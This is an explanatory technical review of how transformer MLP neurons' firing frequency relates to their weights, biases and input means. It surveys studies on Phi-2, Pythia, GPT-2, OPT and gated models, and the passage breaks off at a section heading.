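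Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured the terms of the general formula in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the median of $w\cdot\mu$ was between −1.1 and −1.5, while the median bias was about −0.02. The median size of $w\cdot\mu$ was 48 to 56 times that of the bias. Tuomi's figures imply typical input norms of roughly 1 to 3. At those norms, a neuron with a bias of −0.02 would be predicted to fire on more than 49% of tokens, but the median neuron in the sample fired on 7.6%.

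As in the invented example, this takes only a small part of each input vector. The cosine between $w$ and $\mu$ had a median absolute value of 0.07 to 0.12, so about 1% of the squared norm sets the mean. In an untrained copy of Phi-2, the median was 0.013, as expected by chance in 2,560 dimensions.

The coupling affects how often neurons fire. When Tuomi removed the component along the mean direction from the residual stream entering layer 10, the share of activations above 0.5 rose from 1% to nearly 10%. Removing the same amount along a random direction raised it by only 0.15 percentage points.

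Tuomi also compared how well different quantities rank a layer's neurons by activation frequency. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Predictor in Phi-2 | Needs text? | Rank correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $(w\cdot\mu + b)/\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}$ | Yes | 0.99 |
| $w\cdot\mu + b$ | Yes | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Same, with a random direction of equal length instead of $\mu$ | No, apart from the length | 0.06 to 0.09 |
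| Bias $b$ alone | No | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Input norm $\lVert w\rVert$ alone | No | −0.88 to −0.90 |

The top two rows are less impressive than they look, because a neuron's mean pre-activation and its activation frequency come from the same distribution, and the frequency is nearly always lower when the mean is lower. Tuomi tested this by shuffling the means among the neurons, so that each neuron kept its distribution's shape but received another neuron's mean. The correlation between the new means and the new frequencies was still 0.87 to 0.93. A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted frequencies are accurate.

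The last two rows are more interesting for data-free prediction, since both the bias and the norm rank neurons well without any text. The isotropic formula predicts that, with a negative bias, a larger norm makes $b/\|w\|$ less negative and the neuron more active. But in Phi-2, neurons with larger norms fire less, so their mean pre-activations are more negative relative to their spread. The product $b\|w\|$ becomes more negative with either a more negative bias or a larger norm, so it might well rank Phi-2's neurons better than the ratio. This is a guess that somebody should test after folding, since Tuomi's correlations are for the stored bias and norm separately.

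Tuomi's $\mu$ includes the LayerNorm bias, so folding moves $w\cdot\beta$ from the coupling to the bias. This changes the comparison between the two terms but not the general formula's answer. The shift is usually modest. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Tuomi tested, the LayerNorm bias added 7 to 26% to the residual stream's contribution. In two OPT models, it had the opposite sign and cancelled that contribution almost exactly, leaving a mean pre-activation near zero that did not predict firing.

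Part of $\mu$ can be computed from the weights. Each attention and MLP layer adds a fixed bias to the residual stream, and these biases accumulate. Together with the LayerNorm bias, they supplied 41 to 47% of the mean component in Phi-2, 52 to 84% in Pythia-410M, 26 to 40% in Pythia-1.4B and 10 to 32% in GPT-2-medium. LayerNorm divides the accumulated biases by the stream's length, which still has to be measured on data or guessed. A predictor that used this constant part of $\mu$ would need at most that one number per layer from data, and would probably do better than $b/\|w\|$ alone.

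The rest depends on the input text. In Phi-2, the mean for program code had a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for prose. For a single repeated token, the cosine was close to zero, and in layer 24 the typical activation frequency rose from about 9% to 79% with the same weights. Ordinary text is far from that extreme, but the example shows that no fixed statistic of $w$ and $b$ can predict activation frequency for every input.

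### Thresholds inside the weight vector

A bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that always equals 1. If the residual stream has a nearly constant component, the weights that read it can also act as a bias, and gradient descent will tend to use them. If the loss has gradient $\delta$ with respect to the neuron's pre-activation, the bias changes in proportion to $\delta$ and the input vector $w$ in proportion to $\delta x$, so the coupling $w\cdot\mu$ changes in proportion to $\delta(x\cdot\mu)$. When the component along $\mu$ is steady, $x\cdot\mu$ is close to $\|\mu\|^2$, so the coupling changes about $\|\mu\|^2$ times as fast as the bias. In Phi-2, $\|\mu\|$ was between 6.6 and 10.1, which would make the coupling 44 to 102 times as large as the bias. The measured ratios of 48 to 56 fall within this range, but the agreement may be partly luck because language models train with optimisers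 that rescale the step for each parameter.

Tuomi's measurements on saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M support the same conclusion. The biases start at zero and stay below 0.04 in size throughout training, while the typical size of $w\cdot\mu$ rises from 0.16 at step 512 to about 0.9 by step 4,000. There is no early period in which the bias sets the threshold.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, derived a related effect in a theory of how attention and MLP weights train together. Their neurons have no bias parameter at all. The input is the embedding $u_q$ of the current token $q$ plus a sum of context-token embeddings, weighted by attention. If all these embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

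$$w\cdot x = v\cdot a + \xi_q$$

The vector $a$ lists how much of each context token attention has brought in, $v$ lists the neuron's weights on those tokens, and $\xi_q = w\cdot u_q$ is the neuron's weight on the current token. Since $u_q$ is present at full strength whenever $q$ is the current token, $\xi_q$ receives the same gradient as a bias would on those inputs. Tian and colleagues call $\xi_q$ an implicit bias. In a simplified case with one group of inputs that should activate the neuron and one that should not, they argue that $\xi_q$ typically settles at a negative value. The neuron then fires only if the context matches $v$ well enough.

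There is a different implicit bias for each current token, so a single number cannot summarise it. The overall activation frequency is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{fires}) = \sum_q P(q)\,P(v\cdot a + \xi_q > 0 \mid q)$$

One vector $w$ can also hold several patterns, each with its own current token and threshold, as long as the patterns are orthogonal. Tian and colleagues call this pattern superposition and show a neuron in a small Pythia model that responds to both "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics". If a neuron stores $k$ patterns of equal size, its norm is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as with one pattern. If the patterns are also equally common and never occur together, the neuron fires $k$ times as often. Here a larger norm goes with more firing, whereas Tuomi found the opposite in Phi-2, so the direction of the relationship depends on what the extra weight encodes.

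The theory makes the strong simplifying assumptions that embeddings are orthogonal, that the average gradient signal reaching each neuron stays constant during training, and that attention scores can be treated as free parameters. It explains how a threshold can form without a bias parameter, but Tian and colleagues did not use implicit biases to predict firing in a trained model.

### Two cases where weights go further

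Firing is easiest to predict in Pythia's first MLP layer, because its only input is the embedding of the current token. The attention and MLP parts of each Pythia layer read the same input in parallel, and the model encodes positions inside attention instead of adding them to the residual stream. We can therefore normalise each row of the embedding matrix, compute $w\cdot x + b$ for every token in the vocabulary, and list exactly which tokens activate each neuron, without a Gaussian assumption. For Pythia-160M, with 3,072 neurons per layer, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,304, this takes about 120 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds.

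To turn the list into an activation frequency, we still need to know how often each token appears in text. A neuron that fires only on the token for "the" responds to 0.002% of the vocabulary but to several percent of English text. Token counts are much easier to collect than activations because they can come from any corpus without running the model. In GPT-2, the same calculation would be inexact even in the first layer, because attention and position embeddings change the residual stream before it reaches the MLP.

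The other favourable case is a network with random weights and a known input distribution. Even there, the isotropic formula fails after one layer. If a wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases receives independent Gaussian inputs, its outputs have a positive mean because they are never negative. The weights of a neuron in the next layer may point partly toward that mean or away from it. Although these neurons have no bias either, about a third of them fire on less than 25% or more than 75% of inputs. The general formula predicts the second layer's firing rates well once it includes the mean, which is easy to compute from the first layer's weights.

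*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, extends this idea to deeper networks. The method passes estimates of the mean, the covariance and higher-order departures from a Gaussian shape through the network one layer at a time, without running any inputs. In one test, the last activation function outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected output is the firing probability of a neuron with a bias of −3. With about as much computation as running 5,700 sampled inputs, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. At those probabilities, 5,700 samples would nearly always contain no firings, so sampling could not give a useful estimate.

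These networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and real input distributions as open problems, partly because training gives the weights structure that their approximations do not cover. The calculation also starts from a formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for the text given to a trained language model.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia

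The best-known neuron-level evidence linking biases and norms to rare firing comes from a GPT-2 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who asked whether models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same neurons. They ran five GPT-2 models of the same size on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, to measure the correlation that would arise if individual neurons had no special role. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

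By this standard, 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2-medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2-small are universal. The threshold is arbitrary, and changing it changes these percentages a lot. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure on GPT-2-small with 5 million tokens. At the last checkpoint they studied, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5, and 2.4% with 0.6. The label was fairly stable, since over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

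Gurnee and colleagues found that, compared with other neurons in the same layer, the universal neurons typically had large weight norms, strongly negative biases and low activation frequencies. Their pre-activations had high skew and kurtosis, which means they were usually negative but occasionally very positive. The other neurons' pre-activations usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian variable.

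The general formula should therefore be more accurate for ordinary neurons than for universal ones. For example, a detector's pre-activation might average −2 when its feature is absent and 6 when it is present, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If the feature occurs on 1% of tokens, the neuron fires on 1% of them, but the formula, given the correct overall mean and variance, predicts 2.1%. If the feature occurs on 0.1% of tokens, the formula predicts 0.02%, a fifth of the true value. The formula ranks the two cases correctly but gets both frequencies wrong. A clean feature detector's firing frequency depends on how common the feature is, and $b/\|w\|$ contains no information about that.

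Gurnee and colleagues attribute the negative mean pre-activation of universal neurons to the large negative bias. Tuomi's measurements suggest this is at most part of the explanation. In the original GPT-2-medium, $w\cdot\mu$ was 15 to 18 times as large as the stored bias, and folding in the LayerNorm bias would narrow that gap without closing it. The bias seems to be more a marker of a low mean than its main cause, though it can still be a useful predictor.

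It is hard to tell from this study how useful bias and input norm are for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues picked out universal neurons by their activations and then looked at their weights, whereas a data-free predictor has to infer activations from weights. Even if every universal neuron in GPT-2-medium were among the tenth of its layer with the most negative biases, universal neurons would make up only about 12% of that group. The researchers also did not fit a predictor on some neurons and test it on others, so there is no error rate. And because they report each statistic as a percentile within a layer, their results cannot explain differences between layers, such as the contrast in bias and norm between early and late layers of Pythia.

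The norm in this comparison is $\|w\|^2 + \|w_{\mathrm{out}}\|^2$, which weight decay penalises, so the comparison doesn't test the input norm alone. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that, because of this penalty, only neurons that matter would have large norms. But most of the neurons with the largest norms in GPT-2-medium responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text, which the researchers considered uninteresting. The neuron with the fifteenth-largest norm had almost no direct effect on the relative scores of different tokens. Its large output vector appeared to change the scale of the final LayerNorm, which makes the model's predictions more or less confident. A large norm therefore may not mean that a neuron detects a feature.

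In GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and Pythia-160M, almost all neurons that fired very often had input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, which is hard to explain with either formula. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and few are universal. The output vector has no effect on when its own neuron fires, so the relationship must come from training. The vectors may oppose each other because a neuron that is nearly always on behaves almost linearly, and one that writes against the direction it reads can shrink that component of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues could not fully explain the relationship.

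## Early layers in Pythia and OPT: shared neurons or dedicated detectors

Two 2023 studies of early layers in open language models reached nearly opposite conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from the weights of the Pythia models that early layers use far more superposition than later ones, while firing counts in the OPT models led Voita and colleagues to infer that early layers have more neurons than they need. Neither group compared weights with firing counts in the same model, and later work has changed how much we can conclude from either result.

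### Bias times norm in seven models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues computed $b\|w\|$, the product of a neuron's bias and the norm of its input weights, for every neuron in seven Pythia models. The models range from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons in 6 layers) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons in 32 layers). When they constructed a example with features arranged on a circle, the product became more negative as the features got closer together. In Pythia, it was much more negative in the early layers, which they took as a sign that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use more superposition than the rest.

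Gurnee and colleagues judged the agreement by eye. They plotted the distribution of the product in each layer but did not correlate it with any other measure of superposition, and they had no count of features per layer to correlate it with. In a post about the study, they wrote that they "conclude" that the first quarter of the layers has more superposition. In the revised paper, they wrote only that the weights and the toy models "suggest" it.

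Early and late layers also differ in many other ways. For example, the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, and attention has had more opportunities to add context to it. Any of these differences could correlate with the product as strongly as superposition does. The seven models also aren't independent tests, because they share a basic design and were trained on the same data in the same order.

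### Phrases that share neurons

The activation evidence comes mainly from compound words. Pythia's tokeniser splits "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase has its own meaning. One hypothesis is that early layers turn such sequences into a vocabulary of phrases much larger than the tokeniser's. No two of these phrases can end at the same position, so the model can store many of them on shared neurons with little interference.

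Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words, including "blood pressure", "high school" and "prime factors". For each, they collected 2,000 short snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 with a different second word, and 4,000 with a different first word. They then trained probes to recognise the phrase from the activations of a few neurons on the last token.

Many single neurons could do this almost perfectly, so they looked like dedicated detectors on the probe data. On a wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. This wasn't visible in the probe data because they contained so few kinds of ending.

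Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons for "social security" in one layer. Each also responded to other triggers, some more strongly than to "social security", but the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 4 on "social security" and up to 6 on its other triggers, and no other trigger activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 12 for "social security" and at most 6 for anything else, so a later layer can isolate the phrase with a threshold of 9.

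The study did not count phrases, so it does not show that any layer has more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues consider it evident that there are more features, given how many phrases and names a language model can recognise. They point out that GPT-3 can probably recognise more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). That is plausible, but GPT-3 is a much larger model, and the comparison covers all its layers together.

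If a layer represented its features along arbitrary directions in the space of neurons, individual neurons would look polysemantic even with few features. In a test of this possibility in the early layers of Pythia-1B, the best 50 single neurons picked out compound words better than the best 50 random mixtures of neurons. The individual neurons therefore matter, although this result does not show how many features share each neuron.

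The evidence from compound words also doesn't cover the first MLP layer. In Pythia, that layer receives only the current token, so it cannot detect a two-token phrase, and superposition of phrases can't explain any strongly negative products there. In the 6-layer model, the first quarter of the network consists of that layer and half of the next one.

### Context neurons and model size

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent a single broad context, such as French text or patent documents. One neuron in Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code. The researchers suggest that such contexts matter for so many tokens that it is worth dedicating a whole neuron to each one to avoid interference.

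They were careful about calling these neurons monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and a very rare second trigger could easily go unnoticed. Another neuron identified scientific paper titles with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, yet fewer than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which had been too rare in the probe data to affect the score.

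The contrast between early and middle layers is weaker than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues compared different kinds of feature as well as different layers. They chose compound words as likely candidates for superposition and contexts as likely candidates for dedicated neurons. A fairer comparison would pick neurons at random from each layer and count how many unrelated triggers each neuron has.

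Their results on model size matter for the disagreement with Voita and colleagues. On average, probes needed fewer neurons to recognise a feature in larger models. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. In a small model, one neuron may respond to all words in capitals, while a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The number of neurons needed to recognise compound words hardly changed, although the largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest.

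### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models, which use ReLU, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it never fired on their sample of over 20 million tokens from encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal documents and other text.

Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, where they made up more than 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model. Larger models had more of them. The remaining neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead neurons.

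Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors among the live neurons in the first half of the network, using a sample of over 5 million tokens. They counted a neuron as a detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Each one's tokens are mostly variants of a single word, such as "weather" and "Weather", so most of these neurons can reasonably be said to have one meaning. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly adds tokens that earlier layers don't cover. For over 80% of the detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron, so firing removes information about the current word while promoting words that might come next.

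Voita and colleagues explain the sparsity by the number of concepts per neuron. Early layers deal with shallow patterns such as words, which are few enough that many can have their own neurons, with some neurons left over. Later layers deal with fine distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous for dedicated neurons. On this account, feature density would be low in early layers and high in later ones, whereas the superposition reading of Pythia's weights implies the reverse.

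However, these detectors are a small minority. The 66-billion-parameter model has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, so the 5,351 detectors are about 0.5% of the neurons in its first half. They show that dedicated neurons exist but are little evidence of what the typical live neuron does. A layer in which 70% of the neurons are dead still has about 11,000 live ones, which could be in superposition if they compute more than 11,000 features.

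### What would separate the two readings

Rare firing is compatible with both shared neurons and dedicated detectors, and which is more plausible depends largely on the kind of shallow pattern. The claim that early layers have few patterns to detect is reasonable for single tokens but much less so for phrases. OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. If only one pair in a thousand were worth recognising, there would still be 2.5 million of them, more than the 2.4 million neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model. Voita and colleagues found that larger models also have more neurons specialised in two- and three-token sequences, but this doesn't mean that most phrases have their own neuron.

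Neither study reports the most useful number, the share of live early neurons that have several unrelated triggers. Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons that were good at detecting the compound words they studied. Voita and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to cover 95% of each neuron's firings, which ignores rare triggers. If 960 of a neuron's 1,000 firings are on "weather", the other 40 could each have a different cause.

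Their count is also biased for the rarest neurons. A neuron that fires once per million tokens fires about five times in a sample of 5 million, so about five tokens are enough to account for all its activations, and it looks highly specialised whatever it responds to. The stricter definition of a token detector avoids much of this problem, because it excludes a neuron that fires on "prime factors" but not on most other uses of "factors". For Pythia's first layer, one could avoid sampling altogether by computing the exact list of triggering tokens from the weights, though this works only for single tokens.

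Model size may account for some of the disagreement. OPT models with at least 13 billion parameters have many token detectors from the first layer, whereas in smaller OPT models the number of detectors rises and then falls with depth. The largest Pythia model in the other study has 6.9 billion parameters. Perhaps larger Pythia models would also have more dedicated neurons, but the results on compound words show no sign of that trend for phrases.

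The activation function is another possible cause. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative on every input, its weights receive no gradient, so it can become active again only if its inputs change. GELU, which Pythia uses, has a slope of about −0.012 at a pre-activation of −3, so the weights still receive a gradient, at about 1% of the usual size. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports training a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch with different activation functions. Performance was very similar, but activations were sparser with ReLU than with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. These figures are averages over the whole model, so they don't show whether ReLU causes the difference between early and late layers.

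In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) ran several models on five datasets and counted the dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers. In models with smooth activation functions, which rarely output exactly zero, they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
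|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.5% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

Dead neurons can occur in the first layer without ReLU, as they do in Phi-2. Their near-absence in the gated models is harder to interpret because the criterion is stricter for those models than it looks. SiLU outputs about −0.27 at a pre-activation of −1, so a neuron whose pre-activation varies between −3 and −1 never fires but doesn't count as dead. ReLU doesn't guarantee dead neurons either. Voita and colleagues found none in the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block instead of before it.

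### How early layers lose neurons in training

Both 2023 studies looked only at trained models. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed the sparsity of each layer during training. Their main model had six layers, each with 32,768 ReLU neurons. They recorded how many neurons fired on a single token and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first share by the second gives the average activation frequency of the neurons in use:

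| Layer | Fire on an average token | Fire at least once in a batch | Average frequency of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

As in OPT, unused neurons are most common early in the network. But in OPT, the live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons, whereas here the few neurons left in layer 0 fire very often. Wild and Anderson suggest that the first layer uses a small number of continuous features and that the last layers are closer to on-off switches. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers consist mainly of dedicated word detectors, at least in a model of this size. A layer's average activation frequency can also mislead. In the first column, layer 0 has a slightly higher average than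 layers 4 and 5, although it has by far the most unused neurons.

The pattern emerged during training. On the first batch, 97% of the neurons in layer 0 fired at least once, a higher share than in any other layer. Few neurons switched off during the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rates. The number in use in layer 0 then fell sharply, while the remaining neurons began to fire more often. If unusually large updates had switched neurons off by accident, most should have switched off while the learning rate was highest. Wild and Anderson therefore think the cause is how the layer's features develop.

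A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens has only an 8% chance of firing in a batch of 8,192, so the unused neurons might include many detectors for rare patterns. To test whether they mattered, Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were silent on one batch at step 50,000, about 59,000 neurons or 30% of the total, and forced them to zero for the rest of a million-step run. Accuracy did not change measurably, whereas it collapsed when they removed the same share of neurons at random. If each silent neuron had fired usefully once in 100,000 tokens, together they would have fired more than once for every two tokens, and removing them would probably have lowered accuracy measurably. The test would not have detected the loss of neurons that each fired once in 10 million tokens.

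Another experiment bears on whether a layer needs its silent neurons. In one run, layer 0 ended up using 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons. Wild and Anderson then trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as it had used before. If layer 0 needed 7,455 neurons, it should have used nearly all of them in the new model. It used 1,364, or 18%, close to the previous share of 23%, and the model as a whole performed substantially worse. The number of neurons in use evidently doesn't measure how many features a layer has to represent, which weakens the argument that a layer with many dead neurons represents few concepts.

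The share of neurons in use also depends on the learning rate. Layer 0 used 13% of its neurons at a peak rate of 0.003 and 37% at 0.001. It used the smallest share of any layer at all four rates that Wild and Anderson tried, so the order of the layers is more robust than the percentages.

Research on a newer optimiser also suggests that training dynamics can cause neurons to die. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, which adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all its principal directions have the same size. A neuron with persistently small gradients can still receive very small updates under Muon. It then contributes little, its gradients remain small, and it never recovers. When the researchers also gave every neuron's row an update of the same size, the dead neurons disappeared and the validation loss fell. Many of the neurons that died under Muon were therefore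 probably not surplus, although the change may have lowered the loss in other ways too.

Two open gated models trained with Muon had dead neurons in their early layers. A dead neuron here is one with very small updates and activations, though it may still fire. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 1% of all neurons were dead, and beyond layer ten the share in each layer was below 0.1%. In Laguna-XS.2, 29% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they are unlikely to specialise in one of these fields. They could still respond to something too rare to appear in any of the datasets, but the overlap between datasets and the effect of the optimiser make this less likely for most of them.

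### Evidence on meaning since 2023

Later estimates of feature density fit the superposition reading better, at least for small Pythia models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features with sparse autoencoders and reports a peak in an early MLP layer of Pythia-70M.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) reports that repeated words confound activation-based measures of superposition, even in the first layer. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may only be detecting the word, but a measure that treats the two meanings as separate features would count it as shared. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer distinguished between senses of the same word. This confound may inflate some estimates for early layers, but it can't explain a neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have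 no word in common.

There is also little reason to expect the same pattern across layers in every network. In an image-recognition network, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found more polysemantic units in the deeper of two blocks. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) questions whether the findings on early layers in OPT and GPT-2 apply to gated language models.

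### One trigger or many with the same bias and norm

An idealised case makes it easiest to see whether $b\|w\|$ can tell a shared neuron from a dedicated one. Suppose the features are orthogonal, have strength 1 and never occur together, and a neuron has weight $c$ on each of its triggers and a bias of $-c/2$. Its pre-activation is then $c/2$ when a trigger is present and $-c/2$ otherwise.

| Neuron | Triggers | Weight $c$ | Norm $\lVert w\rVert$ | Bias $b$ | Product $b\lVert w\rVert$ |
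|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detector | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shared neuron | 50 | 1 | 7.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Strong detector | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

The shared neuron has a more negative product than the weak detector, as expected under the superposition reading. But the strong detector, which has only one trigger, has an even more negative product. Such a neuron would be useful in a GELU model like Pythia because its signal is much cleaner. It outputs 1.40 when its word is present and −0.10 when it is absent, compared with 0.35 and −0.15 for the weak detector. Layers full of dedicated word detectors could therefore produce the weight pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found.

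In later work on GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues report that universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. These neurons stand out from the rest of their layer with the same pattern of norms and biases. Since this pattern goes with easier interpretation within a layer of GPT-2, it is doubtful that the same pattern between layers of Pythia indicates polysemanticity.

The link between biases and firing is better founded but still indirect. A negative bias makes a neuron fire less, other things being equal, but in Tuomi's measurements on Pythia-410M, the constant part of the input shifted the pre-activation far more than the biases did. The biases are too small to cause large differences in firing between layers, though they may correlate with the larger shifts that do. Early layers also contain neurons at both extremes of firing frequency. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, most of the neurons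 that fire on nearly every token are in the first quarter of the network.

Dead ReLU neurons can reverse the pattern. Once such a neuron stops receiving gradients, weight decay gradually shrinks its input weights. If their norm falls from 1 to 0.1 while the bias stays at −1, the product goes from −1 to −0.1, which suggests less superposition and more frequent firing even though the neuron is still dead. The ratio $b/\|w\|$ goes from −1 to −10, which correctly suggests that the neuron rarely fires. The ratio is therefore the better predictor of activation frequency for a model like OPT. In Pythia, a strongly negative product is a reasonable first sign that a neuron fires rarely, but finding out whether the neuron has one meaning or many still requires a list of the inputs that activate it.

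## Models without biases: what the weights of gated neurons show

GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Phi-2 have a bias for every MLP neuron. Most recent language models have gated neurons instead, usually without biases. This removes one of the main predictors of firing and makes it less clear what counts as firing.

### Two readings of the input

A gated neuron takes two readings of the normalised residual stream $x$ and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

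$$a = \sigma(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x)$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the residual stream. In SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In GeGLU, which the Gemma models use, $\sigma$ is GELU. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

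The signs of the two readings give four cases, here for SwiGLU:

| Gate reading $w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x$ | Linear reading $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x$ | SiLU of the gate reading | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, whereas a gated neuron can add or subtract it. A negative gate reading closes the gate, which weakens the activation but doesn't remove it. The activation is zero only if one of the readings is exactly zero, which almost never happens, so counting zeros doesn't measure sparsity in gated neurons.

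The bias statistics $b\|w\|$ and $b/\|w\|$ are also uninformative, because they are zero for every neuron. GPT-2's normalisation has a bias that we can fold into the neurons, but Llama's has only gains. Llama's attention and MLP layers also have no biases to add a constant vector to the residual stream. In Phi-2, that vector was the part of the mean input that we could find from the weights.

The norm of $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ means little by itself, because doubling $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and halving $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged for any $\sigma$. The norm of $w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ matters because it determines how sharply the gate opens.

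### What the firing formula predicts

With no bias, the isotropic firing formula gives $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, so it predicts that every gate in every layer is open half the time, whatever its norm. The same result holds without the Gaussian assumption if $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, because the gate opens on exactly one of them. The formula therefore cannot rank neurons by how often their gates open.

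The angle between the two input vectors adds a little information. If their cosine is $\rho$, the isotropic Gaussian assumption implies that both readings are positive with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% for orthogonal vectors and 33% for a cosine of 0.5. We can also predict the average activation. For both SiLU and GELU, $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$, so the activations on $x$ and $-x$ add up to

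$$a(x) + a(-x) = (w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x)$$

(*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses such pairs of opposite inputs to recover a layer's weights from its responses.) Averaged over isotropic inputs, the right-hand side is $w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot w_{\mathrm{in}}$, so the mean activation is half that. A neuron's mean activation should therefore be positive if $w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ point in similar directions and negative if they oppose each other.

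In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) used the sign of this cosine to guess whether a neuron's activations are typically positive or negative, but warned that this method is not very reliable. For example, a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that is involved in predicting "again" has input vectors with a cosine of −0.72, so both readings should be positive on only 12% of tokens and the average activation should be negative. To their surprise, its activations were often positive.

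The same neuron can affect the output even when its gate is closed. When "again" is a plausible next word, the gate reading is slightly negative and the linear reading is positive, so the activation is negative. This negative activation makes "again" more likely. We would miss this effect if we counted the neuron as active only when its gate is open.

As in ungated models, the mean $\mu$ of real inputs could make some gates open far more often than others. Without a bias, the general firing formula gives a firing rate other than one half only when $w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot\mu$ is nonzero, and measuring $\mu$ requires text.

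### Three cosines and six classes

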